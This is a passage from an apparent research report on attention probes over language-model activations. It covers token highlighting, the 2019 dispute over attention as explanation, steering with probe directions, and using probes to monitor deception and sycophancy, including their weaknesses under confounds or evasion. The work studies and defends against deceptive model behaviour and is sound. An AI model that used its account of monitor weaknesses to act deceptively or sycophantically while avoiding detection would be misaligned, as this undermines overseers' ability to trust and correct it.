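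A token can have a large effect on a probe's result even when the information came from earlier tokens. Suppose a correctness probe is applied to "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford." and puts 0.9 of its weight on the full stop. Dropping the full stop's vector could change the result a great deal. But that vector carries information from earlier words, so replacing "Hartford" with "Boston" could also reverse the result, even though "Hartford" itself has almost no weight.

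A token can also affect the probe's output without affecting the model's, because later layers may ignore the direction that the probe reads. An activation cannot influence tokens that the model has already written, so the activation at the full stop cannot have influenced the choice of "Hartford".

Bajwa and Poesio show that a highlight may have little to do with the highlighted word. The two prompts in each of their deception pairs contain the same statement and differ only in whether the system prompt calls the assistant honest or deceptive. For one pair, they coloured only the statement's tokens, so any difference in the scores came from the uncoloured system prompt.

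Their interactive display also centres the colours on the average score of the probed tokens. Token scores of −5, −5 and −2 would look the same as scores of 2, 2 and 5, although the probe would rate the two texts very differently. The user has to hover over a token to see its raw score.

Scores can also be unreliable at positions where the probe was not trained. Sadeghi and Becker fitted directions to the last tokens of texts, then scored each new text by its highest-scoring token. This lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10 for truthfulness and by 0.04 to 0.08 for sentiment, compared with scoring only the last token. Earlier tokens have different class averages and a different spread, so the same score can mean something else there. A direction trained on all positions might have done better, but they did not test one. A heat map made with a last-token direction therefore needs its own evaluation,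 even if the probe works well at the end of the text.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of the models they studied were recurrent networks, which pass information from word to word. An attention layer averaged the resulting vectors with learned weights, and a classifier used the average to make the prediction.

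Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They first compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly a small change to each word would affect the output. On film reviews, the rank correlation averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processed each word separately.

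They then kept the vectors fixed and changed only the weights. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". Another set highlighted "was" and produced the same output, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. In many other texts, they found very different weights that changed the output by at most 0.01. The main exception was identifying diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words seemed decisive in the positive cases.

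Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer and rescaled the remaining weights, as in the formula above. Their models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. In one type of model, the items were sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84–90% of texts neither removal changed the predicted class.

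They also removed items one by one until the prediction changed. Whenever the vectors contained context from other words, removing items in order of gradient was more often faster than removing them in order of weight. With recurrent networks, they often had to remove a large share of the items. Predictions changed sooner when each vector reflected only a few neighbouring words, and sooner still when it reflected a single word.

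Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that the correlations were weak but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained part of the model computes the weights from the text. Jain and Wallace instead searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens, and many different sets of 179 weights give the same single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention offers *an* explanation, and that finding another does not refute it.

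They also tested whether the learned weights were useful by replacing them with equal weights. This lowered the F1 score from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles, where there was little for the weights to explain. They then used the recurrent model's weights in a simple network that processed each word separately. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights. The recurrent model's weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

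Finally, they trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found. In the simple network, the new weights scored only 0.503 on the diabetes task, although they worked as well as the originals on another medical task.

Since then, research on transformers has moved towards removing whole attention heads and measuring the effect, as Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*.

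### What carries over to probes

The objection about context is stronger for probes, because a language model mixes information between positions over many layers before the probe reads it. But a highlighted vector in a causal model can reflect only its own token and earlier ones, whereas the recurrent networks read a text in both directions, so their vectors could reflect any word in it.

Weights are a poor guide to importance here too, and the formula partly explains why. A weight shows how much a token counts but not which prediction it supports. Serrano and Smith often needed to remove slightly fewer items to change a model's decision when they ranked them by weight times gradient instead of by gradient alone. For a standard attention probe, the formula gives the exact effect of dropping each token's vector, so no approximation is needed. Displaying these effects would be more informative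 than displaying the weights.

If all the token scores are equal, the weights make no difference. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reports the related finding that shuffling the weights often hardly affected an ordinary recurrent network, but strongly affected variants designed to make the vectors at different positions less alike. Shuffling a probe's weights takes little compute, as does comparing the probe with a mean-pooled one. If the two probes do equally well, there may be little for the learned weights to explain. Training the probe from several random starting points would also show whether the same tokens keep getting high weights.

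The argument from alternative weights is weaker for a probe, because the display shows the weights the probe used, even if others could have produced the same score. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is also limited here, because their attention layer was part of the model whose predictions they wanted to explain, while a probe's weights are not part of the language model. Even a perfect account of how the probe reached its score would not explain why the language model wrote its answer.

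*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that finding out which input words mattered calls for methods designed for that purpose instead of attention weights. For a probe, this could mean tracing the gradient of its score back through the language model to the input. Replacing a word and running the model again is more direct but takes a new run for every word. Token patching, described earlier, uses such replacements to test whether a correctness probe depends on the question.

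### Does the model use the direction?

Steering is a common test of the third claim. If adding a direction consistently changes the model's behaviour, this is evidence that the direction influences that behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, cautions that this does not explain how the direction has its effect. The added vector may affect several features at once or work through a route that the model does not normally use.

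Bajwa and Poesio tested ways to detect and steer behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained difference-of-means and logistic regression probes on the last token's activation and on the average across tokens, and they also trained an attention probe. They steered with every probe direction except those from the last token. A steering strength of 1 moved the average activation for examples without the behaviour to the average for examples with it.

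They measured steering mainly by the model's judgement of a finished conversation. They steered the tokens of a conversation without the behaviour, asked the model whether the behaviour was present, and compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". A shift of 1 equals the normal difference between conversations with and without the behaviour. The table gives AUROC and the shift at strength 2. The test data was unlike the training data except for sycophancy, where only the subject changed, to arithmetic.

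| Direction | Deception: AUROC | Deception: shift | High stakes: AUROC | High stakes: shift | Sycophancy: AUROC | Sycophancy: shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.669 | Not tested | 0.687 | Not tested | 0.879 | Not tested |
| Difference of means, average | 0.654 | 0.35 | 0.737 | 1.34 | 0.802 | 0.40 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.554 | Not tested | 0.686 | Not tested | 0.847 | Not tested |
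| Logistic regression, average | 0.706 | 0.04 | 0.774 | 0.32 | 0.825 | At most 0.07 |
| Attention | 0.657 | 0.21 | 0.755 | 0.68 | 0.861 | 0.77 |

For deception and high stakes, logistic regression on the average detected best and the difference of means steered best. For sycophancy, the difference of means at the last token detected best, and the attention probe's direction steered best. Much of this reversal probably comes from the data. Sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and differed mainly in the answer at the end, so averaging diluted the difference, while the attention probe could put more weight on the answer. Bajwa and Poesio did not steer with the best sycophancy detector, which might also have steered best.

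Steering changed the model's judgements much more than its behaviour. For each direction and strength, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 24 new replies on a scale from 1 to 10. In the role-play test of deception, the average rating stayed within 1.3 points of its unsteered value of 6.7. In the high-stakes conversations, it rose from 1.7 to at most 2.4.

The two measures could even give conflicting results. In arithmetic, steering with the difference of means at strength 1 raised the sycophancy rating from 1.0 to 9.4, while the model's judgement moved in the opposite direction. The coherence rating of the replies also fell from 8.2 to 4.2. Whether a researcher concludes that a model "uses" a direction can therefore depend on which output they measure.

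Attention probes do not generally provide better steering directions than class averages. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* reports that directions based on class averages were consistently better than attention-probe directions at making three models identify one colour as another. Those averages used only the relevant image tokens, so they avoided the dilution that probably weakened the difference-of-means direction for sycophancy.

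### Why a good detector can steer badly

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal side effects, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. The best truthfulness probes had AUROCs of at least 0.96, but they shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probes steered about as well as the difference of means.

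The two-dimensional example from the start of the report shows how this can happen. The difference of means was (2, 0), and the best probe direction was proportional to (5, −4). The −4 cancels variation in topic when probing, but in steering it pushes the activation along an axis on which true and false statements do not differ, so only 78% of the push goes in the intended direction.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found a more extreme gap between detecting errors and correcting them. They probed seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. The best probes had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73, and in the five largest models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer had a higher AUROC than the probes. Steering along the difference of means corrected no wrong answers in any model at any of the six strengths tested.

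Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may only correlate with errors, or that steering at one layer and one position may be too limited. A simpler possibility is that using the direction makes a model more hesitant without making it more accurate, because a direction that indicates a likely error does not contain the right answer.

Sadeghi and Becker found something similar when they steered three models towards "unknown" on questions about obscure subjects. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering raised the share that became "I don't know" or similar by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 points for a random direction with the same side effect. Among wrong answers where the model had answered correctly in at least one other attempt, steering corrected 3–11%, about as many as the random direction did. This suggests the "unknown" direction affects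 whether a model answers but does little to help it find the right answer.

These experiments steer many positions at once, or a fixed position such as the end of the prompt, so none of them tests an individual highlighted token. A direct test would change the activation along the probe's direction at only the highlighted token, then compare the effect with that of the same change at other tokens.

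### When prediction is enough

A probe can be useful for monitoring whether or not the model uses the probe's direction, as long as the score continues to predict the property. If a flag only sends a text to a stronger classifier or a person, the operator mainly needs to know the probe's error rates on realistic data.

A display can also help a reader decide where to look. If a probe highlights a date in a biography, the reader can look up the date, and the result does not depend on why the probe highlighted it. Readers can't check the deception example this way, so they need the whole context, including the parts the probe did not score.

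Whether highlights help people in practice needs separate evidence. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) concluded from experiments with people that attention displays were not suitable for increasing trust and reliance, even on tasks where attention weights matched other measures of importance well. However, a reviewer can benefit from a monitor without trusting it more. A more relevant experiment would measure whether reviewers find more harmful passages or invented facts with highlights than without them, and how often they miss problems in the unhighlighted text.

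The defence is not enough when the operator expects the probe to work on new kinds of text or against people trying to evade it, because a probe that relies on a confound may fail in those cases. It is also not enough when someone acts on the highlighted words, because deleting them may lower the score while leaving the harmful content in place.

Highlighted tokens also don't show why a model behaved as it did. To show that a model deceived a user because of a particular instruction, an investigator would have to change the instruction, or the activations that carry it, and find that the answer changes.
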